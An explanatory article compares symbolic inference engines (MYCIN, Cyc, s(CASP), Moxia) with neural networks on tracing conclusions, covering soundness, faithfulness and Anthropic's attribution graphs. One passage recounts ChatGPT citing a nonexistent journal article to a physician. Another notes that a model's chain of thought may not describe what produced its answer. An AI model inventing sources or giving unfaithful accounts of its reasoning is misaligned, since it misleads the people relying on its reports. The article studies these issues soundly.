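# Symbolic logic as an alternative to neural networks for tracing how a conclusion was reached, and its limits

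## Derivations, neural networks and what it means to trace a conclusion

In symbolic artificial intelligence (AI), programs store knowledge as explicit statements and draw conclusions from them by rules of logic. This approach led the field in its early decades. Neural networks, which learn from examples by adjusting large numbers of numerical weights, overtook it in the early 2010s and now underlie chatbots such as ChatGPT. Symbolic AI still appeals because its programs can print the steps from their stored statements to a conclusion, so anyone who doubts the conclusion can check them. A neural network has no such chain of steps. *Symbols and Neurons*, a July 2026 review by Stan, Sciavicco and Napoletano, describes a trade-off between early rule-based systems, which were transparent but brittle and hard to scale, and deep networks, which are accurate but opaque.

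### A knowledge base of four statements

Take an old medical rule, that children under eight should not receive the antibiotic tetracycline. It comes from MYCIN, a medical program of the 1970s, though Clancey (1993), who joined that project in 1975, quotes it with a limit of seven years. Suppose a hospital program holds four statements:

- Ann is six.
- Ann has a prescription for tetracycline.
- A patient under eight is a young child.
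- A young child must not receive tetracycline.

In logical notation they look like this:

```
F1   age(ann, 6).
F2   prescribed(ann, tetracycline).
R1   young_child(P) ← age(P, A) ∧ A < 8.
R2   withhold(tetracycline, P) ← young_child(P) ∧ prescribed(P, tetracycline).
```

F1 and F2 are facts, statements that hold without conditions. R1 and R2 are rules. The arrow means "if" and ∧ means "and", so the part to the left of the arrow (the head) holds whenever everything to its right (the body) holds. Together the four make up a knowledge base, and the program that applies rules of inference to it is an inference engine. *Propositional Definite Clauses*, part of an online AI textbook at artint.info, calls statements of this form "definite clauses". They cannot deny anything, so "must not receive" has become the positive instruction "withhold".

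P and A are variables, so a rule that contains them holds for every patient and every age. To apply R1 to Ann, the engine substitutes "ann" for P and 6 for A throughout, which gives an instance of the rule about her alone. One derivation can use several instances of the same rule. In an example from artint.info's *Proofs and Substitutions*, a rule states that a person born in a place was also born in any region that contains the place. The engine applies it twice to conclude that Shakira, born in Barranquilla, was born in Colombia, once for the department around the city and once for the country around the department.

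The only rule of inference is modus ponens, which allows us to conclude B from "B if A" and A. An engine can apply it in two directions.

Forward chaining starts from the facts. The engine puts F1 and F2 on its list of established statements. It then finds that F1 satisfies the first condition of R1, computes that 6 is less than 8, and adds "Ann is a young child". Now both conditions of R2 hold, so it adds "withhold tetracycline from Ann". The engine then stops because no rule yields anything new.

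Backward chaining starts from the question. To establish "withhold tetracycline from Ann", the engine searches for a rule with a matching head and finds R2. It then replaces the goal with two smaller ones, that Ann is a young child and that she has a prescription. Using R1, it replaces the goal about the young child with a goal about her age, which F1 satisfies. F2 satisfies the goal about the prescription. No goals remain, so the answer is yes.

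Forward chaining derives everything that follows from the knowledge base, including conclusions about patients nobody asked about. Backward chaining considers only what is relevant to the question, but it can loop forever. Given "a if b" and "b if a", a simple backward engine never halts, while the forward procedure does halt (artint.info).

For Ann, both directions produce the same derivation. Brachman and Levesque (2005) draw such a derivation as a tree, with the conclusion at the root and entries from the knowledge base at the leaves:

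```
withhold(tetracycline, ann)              by R2, with P = ann
├── young_child(ann)                     by R1, with P = ann, A = 6
│   ├── age(ann, 6)                      F1
│   └── 6 < 8                            arithmetic
└── prescribed(ann, tetracycline)        F2
```

A premise is a fact or rule that a derivation uses without deriving it. The four premises of this derivation are the two facts and the two rules. A reader who checks Ann's age can easily forget that the age limit is also an assumption.

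### What soundness guarantees

Engines of this kind have a mathematical guarantee called soundness, which means that everything they derive is a logical consequence of the knowledge base. A statement is a logical consequence if it is true in every model of the knowledge base. A model is an interpretation, or assignment of true or false to each elementary statement, that makes every fact and rule true. A rule is false only when its whole body is true and its head is false. A proof procedure is complete if it can derive every logical consequence.

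A short proof by contradiction shows that forward chaining is sound. Suppose the engine derived a statement that is not a logical consequence. Let h be the first such statement, and consider a model in which h is false. The engine added h using a rule whose body it had already established. The statements in that body are true in every model, because h was the first to fail. In this model, the rule therefore has a true body and a false head, which makes it false. But every rule must be true in a model, so the engine can derive only logical consequences.

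The proof establishes only that the conclusion is true if the premises are. Barua, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Symbolic Reasoning Methods in Neural Architectures and Large Language Models*, gloss soundness as "no false conclusions", which overstates the guarantee. Suppose Ann is sixteen, but a clerk has typed her age as 6, and she has no other reason to avoid tetracycline. The engine derives that she is a young child and that the hospital should withhold the drug. Every step is correct, but the conclusion is false. The proof tree is identical to the one for a girl who really is six.

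The tree helps to find the mistake, but only once somebody knows that the conclusion is false. A sound procedure can reach a false conclusion only if a premise is false, and artint.info's *Knowledge-Level Debugging* describes how to search for that premise. A physician who sees that the advice is wrong starts at the root and checks the statements on the level below. Ann does have a prescription, but she is not a young child, so the physician checks the statements used to derive that she is. F1, the statement that Ann is six, is also false, and since nothing lies beneath it in the tree, it is the error. The physician had to answer only three yes-or-no questions about the patient, and none about how the program works.

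Missing premises cause the opposite problem. If the clerk leaves Ann's age blank, the engine cannot derive that tetracycline should be withheld, so it returns "no" to the query "withhold tetracycline from Ann?" That answer means only that the knowledge base does not settle the question, and a nurse who took it as permission to give the drug would be making a serious mistake.

### How a neural network reaches an answer

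A large language model, the type of neural network behind ChatGPT, may well give the same advice about Ann, but it gets there by a different kind of arithmetic. The program splits the question into short pieces of text and converts each piece into a long list of numbers, which pass through many layers. In the simplest kind of layer, each node multiplies the incoming numbers by its weights, adds up the results, and applies a simple function to the sum, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. The results, called activations, are the input to the next layer. The last layer produces a score for every piece of text that could come next. The program uses these scores to pick a piece, appends it to the text, and repeats the whole calculation for the next piece.

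The network gets its weights from training, not from a person writing them by hand. Training starts from more or less arbitrary values, compares the network's output with real examples, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. After very many of these shifts, the network gives useful answers.

Anyone who holds a network's weights can recompute every activation exactly, but has no labels for what the numbers mean. A physician can confirm or reject F1 because it is a claim about Ann, whereas a weight of 0.37 is not a claim, so it cannot be true or false or serve as a premise. No single weight holds the tetracycline rule, either. Stan and colleagues list the obstacles: a network's knowledge is spread over many parameters, its layers compose so that a local change can interact with others in complex ways, and it can rely on correlations that predict the right answer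 but mean nothing to the people who use it. Deleting R1 from the knowledge base removes exactly the conclusions that depended on it, but there is no comparable list of what will change when some of a network's weights are altered.

Each layer's activations cause the next layer's but do not imply them, so the step between layers is not an inference either. The concept of soundness therefore does not apply to it.

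A language model can write out reasons. Its chain of thought, the text it produces as reasoning before it answers, may state that Ann is six, that six is under eight, and that young children should not have tetracycline. But this text is also output from the layers, and its resemblance to the tree above does not show that it describes what produced the answer.

### Four questions in one

"Tracing a conclusion" can mean settling any of four questions:

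- Does the conclusion follow from the premises?
- Did the system in fact reach it this way?
- Are the premises true?
- Can a person understand the account?

Soundness concerns whether the conclusion follows from the premises. The premises can still be false, as the clerk's typing error shows, and an inference engine cannot check Ann's real age against anything outside its knowledge base.

Whether the system actually reached its answer this way is a question of faithfulness. An explanation is faithful if it reports the computation that produced the answer. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing people find an explanation. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) points out that even a correct explanation can be unfaithful, because the system may have reached the right answer by another route.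 For example, a network might learn to advise against tetracycline whenever a patient's notes mention a school. It gives the right advice for Ann, and a second program prints the derivation tree as the explanation. The conclusion follows, the premises are true, and any nurse can read the tree. But the tree misreports how the network reached its advice, which matters because the network would also advise against tetracycline for a forty-year-old teacher whose notes mention a school.

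People cannot detect an unfaithful explanation by inspecting it. Jacovi and Goldberg observe that anyone able to judge whether an explanation matches the model would already understand the model and not need the explanation. Better decisions by users don't show that an explanation is faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. Users would soon make better decisions with these highlights than without them, although the highlights have no connection to how the system reached its answers. Because any simplified account of a complex model loses information, Jacovi and Goldberg expect perfect faithfulness to be out of reach and call for measures of how faithful an explanation is. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, reports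 that researchers still depend on indirect tests that rest on different assumptions, and that the results can vary across tasks and models.

An inference engine does much better here, because its derivation is a record of the computation rather than an explanation that a separate program produced afterwards. Jacovi and Goldberg warn, however, that "inherently interpretable" is only a claim until someone has tested it. They cite attention mechanisms, components of language models that many researchers took to be self-explanatory until later work cast doubt on them. The derivation also leaves out the search. The tree for Ann faithfully shows which premises and inferences support the conclusion, but not whether the engine worked forwards or backwards, or how many dead ends it tried.

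Stan and colleagues caution that symbolic form alone does not make an explanation comprehensible, and that much depends on its size, its logical format and how things in it are named and grouped. A tree with five lines is easy to read, but one with fifty thousand can be sound and faithful and still be of no use to a nurse. Short rules can also be hard to understand. Clancey knew what every word of the tetracycline rule meant but could not see why the rule was correct.

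### Three positions

Advocates of systems that reason in explicit rules argue that a derivation shows, by construction, both whether the conclusion follows and how the system reached it, so people can concentrate on the premises. Computer scientist Brandon Colelough, interviewed by Nicola Jones for the November 2025 Scientific American article *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?*, sees this transparency as a reason to use symbolic methods in high-risk fields such as medicine. However, somebody has to supply the rules.

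Others would keep the neural network and trace it directly, by finding out what its weights and activations do. The case for keeping it is mostly about ability. Richard Sutton, a computer scientist who has argued since 2019 that learning from data at scale works better than building in knowledge by hand, told the same reporter that adding a symbolic element "is probably a mistake". His argument is not about traceability. But if he is right about ability, the systems people most want to trace will be neural networks, and a method that works only on rule-based programs will not work on them.

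The remaining proposal is a neurosymbolic system, in which a neural network supplies premises and a logic engine reasons from them. This is one kind of design that builds neural and symbolic parts together from the start, and such designs account for 123 of the 273 studies that Stan and colleagues reviewed. In Ann's case, a network might convert a doctor's dictated note into the fact that she is six, and the engine would reason from that fact. The derivation would faithfully record the engine's reasoning, but not how the network got the number from the recording. If the doctor said "sixteen" and the network put out 6, the tree would trace the conclusion back only as far as F1, as it did with the clerk's error.

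## The case for reasoning in explicit rules

By the mid-1970s, MYCIN, the program that used the tetracycline rule, could explain its questions and conclusions to a physician in English. Researchers at Stanford built it to advise on serious infections, often before a laboratory had identified the organism. The explanations needed little added programming because MYCIN reasoned by backward chaining. It worked backwards from a goal, so each question it asked came from a specific rule and served that goal.

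### WHY and HOW

If the hospital program has no age on file for Ann, it prompts the nurse to enter it. The program needs her age to determine under R1 whether she is a young child, and then under R2 whether to withhold tetracycline. To explain why it needs the age, the program only has to print the rule it is trying and the goal that rule serves.

*Methods for Generating Explanations* (Scott, Clancey and colleagues, 1977) describes how MYCIN explained its reasoning. The program stored each consultation as a "history tree", in which every node was a goal. Each node recorded how the program had tried to reach the goal, by asking the user or by trying rules, and whether each rule had succeeded. The command WHY moved up the tree to show the purpose of a question, and HOW moved down it to show the evidence for a statement.

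In a sample session, MYCIN's fifteenth question was whether the patient had caught the infection in hospital. The physician typed WHY, and the program displayed the question's purpose, which was to determine the category of the organism. It had already established that the organism was Gram-negative (the result of a standard staining test), rod-shaped, and able to grow with or without oxygen. If the infection did not come from the hospital, Rule 37 would supply strong evidence that the organism belonged to the Enterobacteriaceae, a family of bacteria that includes *E. coli*. A second WHY brought up the next goal, the identity of the organism, and Rule 3, which used the category to find it. The physician then used HOW to trace the finding about oxygen, and the program cited Rule 27. For the stain result, it displayed "You said so" and the number of the question the physician had answered.

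MYCIN could translate any of its rules into English because its developers had composed them all from about 60 basic functions, each with its own English template. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a history of this work, recounts that Edward Shortliffe first added a command to display the current rule in program code, to help with debugging, and that the group then saw that an English version would help physicians.

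The history tree also held the rules that had failed, so a physician could ask why MYCIN had ruled out streptococcus. The program would report what had blocked the rules for identifying streptococcus.

MYCIN could explain only what its developers had written as rules. They first wrote the procedure for choosing drugs as ordinary program code, and MYCIN could not justify those choices until the additions that Clancey describes in *Details of the Revised Therapy Algorithm*. The WHY command also had one fixed meaning. According to *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, the program took it as a request for the rule that contained the current goal and for the goal that the rule served. A physician who wanted to know why the rule itself was true got no answer.

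### Was the advice any good?

Few hospitals would want explanations if they had to accept worse advice to get them. *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) reported a blinded comparison of MYCIN with physicians. A doctor who did not know MYCIN's methods picked ten difficult cases of meningitis from a county hospital's records. The researchers wrote a summary of each case and gave it to MYCIN, five Stanford specialists in infectious diseases, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student. Including the treatment the patient had actually received, there were ten prescriptions for each case.

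Eight specialists from other institutions then judged all 100 prescriptions without knowing who had written them or that one of the prescribers was a computer program. A prescription counted as acceptable if the specialist considered it equivalent to his own choice or a reasonable alternative.

| Prescriber | Ratings of "acceptable" (of 80) | Cases acceptable to most evaluators (of 10) | Cases in which treatment missed a treatable organism |
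|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 65% | 7 | 0 |
| Five Stanford specialists | mean 55.5%, range 42.5% to 62.5% | 3 to 5 each | 0 or 1 each |
| Research fellow | 60% | 5 | 1 |
| Actual treatment | 57.5% | 7 | 0 |
| Resident | 45% | 3 | 1 |
| Medical student | 30% | 1 | 3 |

The evaluators disagreed with one another, so a rating of 65% does not mean that MYCIN was wrong a third of the time. For one patient, MYCIN and four of the evaluators prescribed penicillin. The other four wanted a second drug as well and rated penicillin alone unacceptable.

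MYCIN received 52 acceptable ratings and the best specialist received 50, but these ratings all came from the same ten patients, so they don't show that MYCIN was better. Yu and colleagues name the small number of cases as their main limitation. The study supports the more modest claim that a program could reason in readable rules and still match specialists at a narrow task, though people had done part of the work by examining the patients and writing the summaries.

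Teach and Shortliffe's *An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes* (1981) reported how 146 physicians rated fifteen capabilities of programs of this kind, on a scale from −2 (unimportant) to +2 (important). The ability to explain decisions came first, at 1.42, while "Should never make an incorrect diagnosis" scored −0.45. Teach and Shortliffe concluded that physicians would reject a program that gave advice dogmatically, however accurate the advice was.

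The answers don't fully support that conclusion. The question was about *never* making a mistake, and a physician who does not insist on perfection may still care more about accuracy than about explanations. The sample was also sympathetic, since 85 of the 146 physicians had signed up for a course on medical computing and the rest had ties to Stanford. Still, the physicians ranked explanation above portability, lower costs and common sense, and those who had not signed up for the course did not differ noticeably in their demands.

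### Asking why until the answers run out

*Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (Lenat and Marcus, 2023) is the most ambitious recent statement of the position. Gary Marcus is a cognitive scientist and a prominent critic of large language models. Doug Lenat led Cyc, a project that has spent four decades writing common sense by hand as logical statements for an inference engine to use. Its knowledge base took about 2,000 person-years to build and holds tens of millions of statements, such as that animals have heads and that two horses do not share a head.

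Lenat and Marcus list sixteen requirements for a general AI that people could trust where mistakes have serious consequences. The first is explanation, and four others are kinds of reasoning: deduction, induction, analogy, and abduction (inference to the best explanation). The system should handle words like "every" and "some", and nested attitudes such as "she hopes that he believes". It should model the people it talks to, revise its beliefs when new information arrives, weigh arguments for and against, and keep track of the context in which a statement holds. It should know what it does and does not know and follow explicit ethical principles. Finally, it needs adequate speed, enough command of language and of the physical world for the task, and broad knowledge.

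Lenat and Marcus think a person should be able to keep asking "Why is that?" of an explanation and get more and more basic answers, until they reach first principles or facts the system took as given. Every premise should come with its source, and the explanation should be as short as the listener's knowledge allows. They concede that people rarely hold one another to this standard, but point out that we do expect it in science and in important decisions about health or money.

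For Ann, the first "why" leads to her prescription and the statement that she is a young child. The second leads to her age and the limit of eight. A third should show who set that limit and when, which would be useful even in this small example because R1 doesn't include the source of the limit.

Lenat and Marcus contrast this with a case that a physician described in January 2023. He asked ChatGPT for the source of a surprising answer, and it named a real journal and real researchers, but the article did not exist. A language model composes citations the same way it composes the rest of its text. An engine that records sources instead looks up an entry that somebody attached to the premise, so the entry may contain that person's mistake, but the engine cannot have invented it.

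### A daughter's first step

One of their examples uses such a derivation to work out from everyday knowledge whether a parent who sees their daughter take her first step is smiling.

The situation goes into logic as a single statement, A0. It says that there is a person p with a daughter d, that p sees an event e in which d walks, and that there was no earlier event in which d walked. Six pieces of common sense connect this to the question:

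- A1. People love their children.
- A2. It makes you happy to find out that someone you love has accomplished something significant.
- A3. People smile at things that make them happy.
- A4. A first step counts as a significant accomplishment.
- A5. If you see an event, you know who is doing what.
- A6. A person's daughter is one of their children.

With the conclusion at the root, as in the tree for Ann, the derivation looks like this:

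```
p is smiling                                  by A3
└── e makes p happy                           by A2
    ├── p loves d                             by A1
    │   └── d is p's child                    by A6
    │       └── d is p's daughter             A0
    ├── d has accomplished something          by A4
    │   └── d is walking for the first time   A0
    └── p knows that d is walking             by A5
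        └── p sees d walking                  A0
```

The engine in the example finds the answer by contradiction. It assumes that p is *not* smiling, then combines statements two at a time. From A6 and A1 it derives that people love their daughters, and from that and A0 that p loves d. About half a dozen steps later it has derived both a statement and its negation. Because it takes A0 to A6 as true, the assumption must be false, so p is smiling.

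Lenat and Marcus call this an argument and not a proof. Every inference is sound, but most of the premises are default rules, which hold unless an exception is known. In logic A1 reads:

```
(∀x)(∀y) ((is-a(x, Person) ∧ parent(x, y)) ⇒ loves(x, y))
```

The symbol ∀ means "for any", so the formula applies to every parent and every child without exception. Taken literally, it is false, so the conclusion is only very likely, and it becomes less certain as the chain of rules gets longer. If each of six default rules holds in 95% of cases, independently of the others, all six hold in about 74% of cases. Lenat and Marcus report that Cyc often produces arguments a hundred steps long. Even if each rule held in 99% of cases, all hundred steps would hold only about 37% of the time. When a step fails, the argument no longer supports the conclusion, though the conclusion may still be true, since p might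 be smiling for some other reason.

Cyc deals with this by collecting arguments on both sides. Suppose that most Spaniards speak Spanish at home, that most residents of the city of Vitoria speak Basque, and that Fred is a Spaniard who lives in Vitoria. Cyc finds an argument for each language and applies a further rule that gives priority to the more specific one, so it concludes that Fred speaks Basque. According to Lenat and Marcus, Cyc keeps a complete trace of every argument for and against, with the source of each fact and rule.

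A derivation can also give investigators something new to check. In a project with the Cleveland Clinic, Cyc received statistical links between genetic mutations and diseases, many of them spurious, and searched for a chain of causes that could explain each link. One chain led from a mutation to early osteoporosis in about ten steps. It implied that the patient's level of active vitamin D would be slightly raised, a prediction that the correlation alone would not have provided and that researchers could check in the patient database.

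These reports come from Cyc's founder, and outsiders can do little to verify them. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (Tudor, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) accepts the sixteen requirements but objects that Cyc is proprietary and complex, with more than 1,100 specialised reasoning programs. It proposes to meet the same requirements with s(CASP), an open-source engine that relies on a few mechanisms.

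### Explaining a "no"

Like MYCIN, s(CASP) starts from a question and reasons backwards. When a query succeeds, the record of its derivation is the justification. s(CASP) also justifies the answer to a failed query, using the derivation of the negated query.

Take Bob, who is twelve and also has a prescription for tetracycline. The hospital program cannot derive that it should withhold the drug, and a simple engine would just return "no". To derive the negation, an engine of this kind turns the rule round. R2 requires a patient to be a young child *and* to have a prescription, so it is enough to show that one of the two conditions fails:

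```
not withhold(tetracycline, bob)
└── not young_child(bob)
    ├── age(bob, 12)                 from Bob's record
    └── 12 is not less than 8        arithmetic
```

Now suppose the clerk has left Ann's age blank. The answer to the query about her is also "no", but her tree ends with a statement that the program has no evidence of her age. A nurse who reads the two trees can see that Bob is old enough for the drug and that nobody has entered Ann's age. From the answers alone, she could not have told the two cases apart.

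The s(CASP) language has a separate symbol for each of these situations. One kind of negation means that there is no evidence for a statement, and the other means that the statement is definitely false. This also makes the assumptions in default rules more explicit than in the formula about loving parents. For example, one rule can be that X flies if X is a bird and there is no evidence that X is abnormal, and a second rule can classify penguins as abnormal. The derivation that a bird called Tweety flies then shows that the conclusion depends on having no evidence that Tweety is an exception.

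Tudor and colleagues add that s(CASP) can turn its justifications into English or navigable web pages. One application they mention is an adviser for physicians who treat chronic heart failure.

### Explanations that cannot add a step

A language model that turns a derivation into prose might add a plausible step that the engine never took. *Moxia* (Bruno, 2026) describes a program for mathematics problems that prevents this. A small language model rewrites the problem in a fixed format, though many problems don't need the model. Ordinary algebra software then works out the answer and records each step with its reason and result. A separate component puts the record into words. It contains no language model and isn't given the problem, so it can draw only on the record.

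One problem is to count the ways seven people can sit at a round table if no two of three particular people are neighbours. The language model contributes only the numbers 7 and 3. The algebra software first counts the ways to seat the other four people, which is 3! = 6. There are four gaps between them, and the three people can go into different gaps in 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 ways. The answer is 6 × 24 = 144, and the printed explanation consists of exactly these steps.

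On the 5,000 test problems in MATH, a standard collection of competition mathematics, Bruno reports 4,780 correct answers, no wrong ones and 220 abstentions. All but ten of the correct answers come with a derivation. The abstentions also support the case for explicit rules, because a program that finds no applicable rule can stop and report where it stopped.

But Bruno built Moxia's 5,741 problem types with these problems in mind and makes no claim about unseen ones, so the score mostly measures how many kinds of problem he has written down. General-purpose methods produced only 14.5% of the correct answers, and 5% on the hardest level. When Moxia was tested on collections of word problems it was not designed for, between 68.4% and 95.7% of the answers it gave were correct. Many of the errors arise when the language model misreads the text and the algebra software then solves the wrong problem,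 in Bruno's words, "faithfully and wrongly". Bruno is an independent researcher reporting on his own system, and he has published the results for each problem but not the program.

Even here, a second account of the same computation could be wrong. For about two thirds of the correct answers, Moxia also writes a formal theorem for a proof checker, a small program that mechanically verifies each step. When Bruno first ran the checker on the theorems for this test, seven failed, and two of those were false statements attached to correct answers. He repaired them before publication. The checker caught these errors because the theorems were in a formal language, and it could not have checked a paragraph of English.

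### Rudin's argument against explaining black boxes

MYCIN and Cyc depend on rules that people write by hand. Computer scientist Cynthia Rudin made a related case for models that learn from data. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), she argued that decisions about people's health or liberty should come from models simple enough to read.

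A common way to explain an opaque model is to train a second, simpler model to imitate it. Rudin objected that if the imitation agreed with the original in every case, it could replace the original. If it agrees in only some cases, say 90%, it misdescribes the original in the rest, and the person who receives an explanation cannot tell whether their own case is one of those.

Her argument would be weak if readable models made worse predictions, but she denied that they generally do. Her best-known evidence concerns COMPAS, a commercial program that scores defendants in US courts on their risk of committing another crime and can draw on more than 130 items of information. Using data from Broward County in Florida, she and her colleagues used a program to search for the best short list of rules. The resulting rules predict a new arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two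 or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. They were about as accurate as COMPAS. Rudin argued that simple models often do this well when the data consist of meaningful items such as ages and test results, because many different models then fit about equally well and some of them are likely to be simple.

The main reply is that much data is not like that. A photograph consists of millions of pixels and a doctor's note is a string of words, and no pixel means anything by itself. Nobody has found a short list of rules that answers questions in English as well as a large language model. For images, Rudin and her colleagues have built networks that justify a classification by comparing parts of a picture with stored examples, but the comparison still depends on unlabeled numbers that the network learned.

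So her argument is strongest where the inputs are already labelled. If Ann's age and prescription are fields in a database, there is no good reason to use an opaque model to get from them to the advice. If the age has to come from a recording of a doctor's voice, the short rule can't be applied until something else has recognised the words.

Rules can also be learned from data, which weakens the complaint that somebody has to write them all. Tudor and colleagues describe FOLD, a family of algorithms that learns default rules with exceptions, like the one about birds and penguins, from small sets of examples. They report accuracy comparable to that of deep learning, though two of the five researchers, Wang and Gupta, helped develop the algorithms.

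### Correcting a premise

In 1973 G. Anthony Gorry, then working on a kidney disease program at MIT, wrote an essay that strongly influenced MYCIN's developers. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research* quotes his demand that a program identify its steps and facts for the expert "so that he can correct one or more of them if necessary".

Such a correction works only if the explanation is faithful. If a hospital decides that the age limit for tetracycline should be seven, a developer can change one number in R1 of the rule-based program. The advice for seven-year-olds changes at once, while the advice for Ann, who is six, stays the same. The network, however, advises against tetracycline whenever a patient's notes mention a school, and a second program prints R1 as the explanation. Editing the printed rule would not change the network's advice, because the network did not use R1 to produce it.

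Explicit rules also help a developer see what else a change will affect. For each medical quantity, MYCIN kept one list of the rules that used it and another of the rules for inferring it. When a user asked how MYCIN decided that an organism was only a contaminant, the program found ten rules and offered to print them. Cyc's developers have a tool that warns them when a new statement appears to contradict an old one. Often both statements are true, but in different periods or settings.

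With default rules, though, a small edit can have surprising effects. Deleting the rule that penguins are abnormal adds the conclusion that penguins fly, whereas deleting a rule from the four-statement knowledge base can only remove conclusions. Developers therefore have to test their edits as well as read them. Before Bruno adds or widens a problem type in Moxia, he replays an archive of earlier problems to check that he won't lose any correct answers.

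## The case for neural networks, and how far their reasoning can be traced

MYCIN advised on infections, and Moxia solves the kinds of problem its developer wrote down. A large language model can discuss infections, solve mathematics problems and write sonnets. Defenders of neural networks argue that no other method has produced this range of ability, and that perhaps none can.

### Is there a readable alternative?

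A connectionist system consists of many simple, similar units, and its abilities come from the connections between them. Brains and neural networks are both connectionist. Evolution seems to have made animals more intelligent largely by giving them more neurons, even though a large head makes human birth dangerous. Programmers spent decades on specialised systems for recognising images, transcribing speech and translating, and neural networks overtook most of them within a few years.

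This record suggests that general intelligence needs a connectionist system, but doesn't prove it. Evolution works by small changes and without a plan, so it might produce networks even if an engineer who understood the problem could do better. A computer chip is also made of many simple units, yet it runs programs that people can read.

If general intelligence does need such a system, today's networks are probably the easiest kind to inspect. Most of their computation is multiplication by matrices, which are tables of weights. The layers run in a fixed order, and a researcher can stop the calculation at any point, copy every number, change one and run the rest again. Nobody can do that with a brain, where neurons fire at irregular times and measuring the strength of even one connection is a major task.

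Defenders also argue that a network's reasoning is hard to trace because of what it has learned, not because it is made of matrices. Researchers have worked out in detail how some small networks do simple arithmetic. A model trained on every kind of text has to represent whatever people write about, including things that never existed, and any system that predicted text equally well would also be complicated. Even Cyc, whose statements can be read one at a time, contains tens of millions of them.

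Neural networks are hard to trace only partly because of their size. They also store more concepts than they have nodes, an arrangement called superposition, so one node may respond to several unrelated things. Cyc also contains many statements, but none is about horses in one context and tax law in another.

A network may still have a readable equivalent. For example, a network with a single node might compute 8 minus the patient's age, replace a negative result with zero, and advise against tetracycline if the result is above zero. A decision tree, which is a series of yes-or-no questions, can do the same with the single question of whether the patient is under eight.

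The same rewriting works for any network built from nodes of this kind. Each node is on if its sum is positive and off otherwise. Once we know which nodes are on, the rest is multiplication and addition, so a tree can test the nodes one by one and put a simple formula at the end of each branch. However, each extra node can double the number of branches. Ten nodes give up to 1,024 branches, and three hundred give up to about 2 × 10⁹⁰, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

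A network can have a readable translation that no one could have found directly. The equivalent decision tree gives the same answer as the network in every case, but for many tasks a program that learns decision trees from examples would never find it in any practical amount of time. So the common complaint about research on networks, that developers should have written the readable version in the first place if researchers can translate a network into readable steps, overlooks how hard that version can be to find.

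Opponents can reply that decision trees are an unfairly weak alternative. Chess programs played well using handwritten rules for judging positions before neural networks replaced those rules, and the rules would presumably have kept improving with more work. Readable systems could therefore plausibly become more capable than they are now, though progress would be slower. Whether they could ever match a language model is unknown.

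Another reply comes from security, where engineers restrict how a program is written from the start, for instance by using a formal language that makes it fairly easy to prove things about the program. Proving even a modest fact about an arbitrary program can be extremely hard, even if the program is short. For example, a short program can repeatedly halve a whole number if it is even, or triple it and add one if it is odd. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. The Collatz conjecture holds that every positive starting number eventually reaches 1, but nobody has proved it. Training does not exclude such calculations from a network's weights, so a network that works well may still contain parts that nobody can prove safe.

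Developers could keep matrices and still restrict how the parts of a network connect. One module would predict events, another would evaluate them, and people could monitor a narrow channel between the two. Defenders of today's networks welcome such designs but doubt that much of a network can be divided this way, because flexible intelligence seems to need large areas without fixed divisions.

For existing networks, the practical question is how much of their reasoning people can recover afterwards. Researchers can trace an answer through the activations or read the model's chain of thought.

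### From Dallas to Austin

In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published a method for drawing the main steps behind a single answer as a diagram called an attribution graph. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model from 2024.

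In one example, the model completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". A person would first work out that Dallas is in Texas. The model might have done so too, or it might have memorised the answer from a similar sentence.

Because single nodes respond to unrelated things, the researchers first train a second network to imitate part of the model. A language model has two main kinds of layer. Attention layers carry information from one position in the text to another, and layers called MLPs (multi-layer perceptrons) process the information at each position. The second network, a cross-layer transcoder, imitates the MLPs. Its units are called features. There are millions of them, but only a few are active at a time, which makes it more likely that each one stands for something a person can recognise. At layer ℓ it computes:

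```
a(ℓ) = JumpReLU( W_enc(ℓ) · x(ℓ) )
ŷ(ℓ) = W_dec(1→ℓ) · a(1) + … + W_dec(ℓ→ℓ) · a(ℓ)
```

Here x(ℓ) is the list of numbers the layer receives, a(ℓ) lists the activations of its features, and ŷ(ℓ) is the transcoder's estimate of the MLP's output. W_enc and W_dec are tables of weights, and JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero. The second line adds up contributions from the current layer and all earlier ones. Training reduces the squared difference between the estimate and the real output, and penalises having many features active at once.

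The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, with about 235 active on average for each piece of text. Researchers label a feature by looking at texts that activate it. In the Dallas prompt, some active features respond to Texas and others to the idea of a capital.

The transcoder's estimates are far from perfect, with a normalised error of 21.7%, so the researchers add the missing amounts as "error nodes" for the prompt under study. They also copy the model's attention patterns, which determine the positions it draws information from. With these corrections, the substitute exactly reproduces the original's output. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) explains that this match holds only for that prompt, because the errors differ between prompts.

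The researchers next calculate how much each feature influences the answer. The direct effect of one feature on another is the first feature's activation multiplied by the weight of the connection between them. The researchers take the absolute values of these effects and scale them so that the inputs to each node add up to 1. They then multiply the scaled effects along each path from a feature to the answer and add up the products.

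Suppose, using invented numbers, that "Texas" supplies 0.6 of the input to "say Austin", and "Dallas" supplies half of the input to "Texas". The path from "Dallas" through "Texas" then has strength 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. If "Dallas" also supplies 0.1 of the input to "say Austin" directly, its total influence is 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4. For a whole graph, the sum over all paths is A + A² + A³ + …, where A is the table of scaled effects. This sum equals (I − A)⁻¹ − I, where I is the identity matrix.

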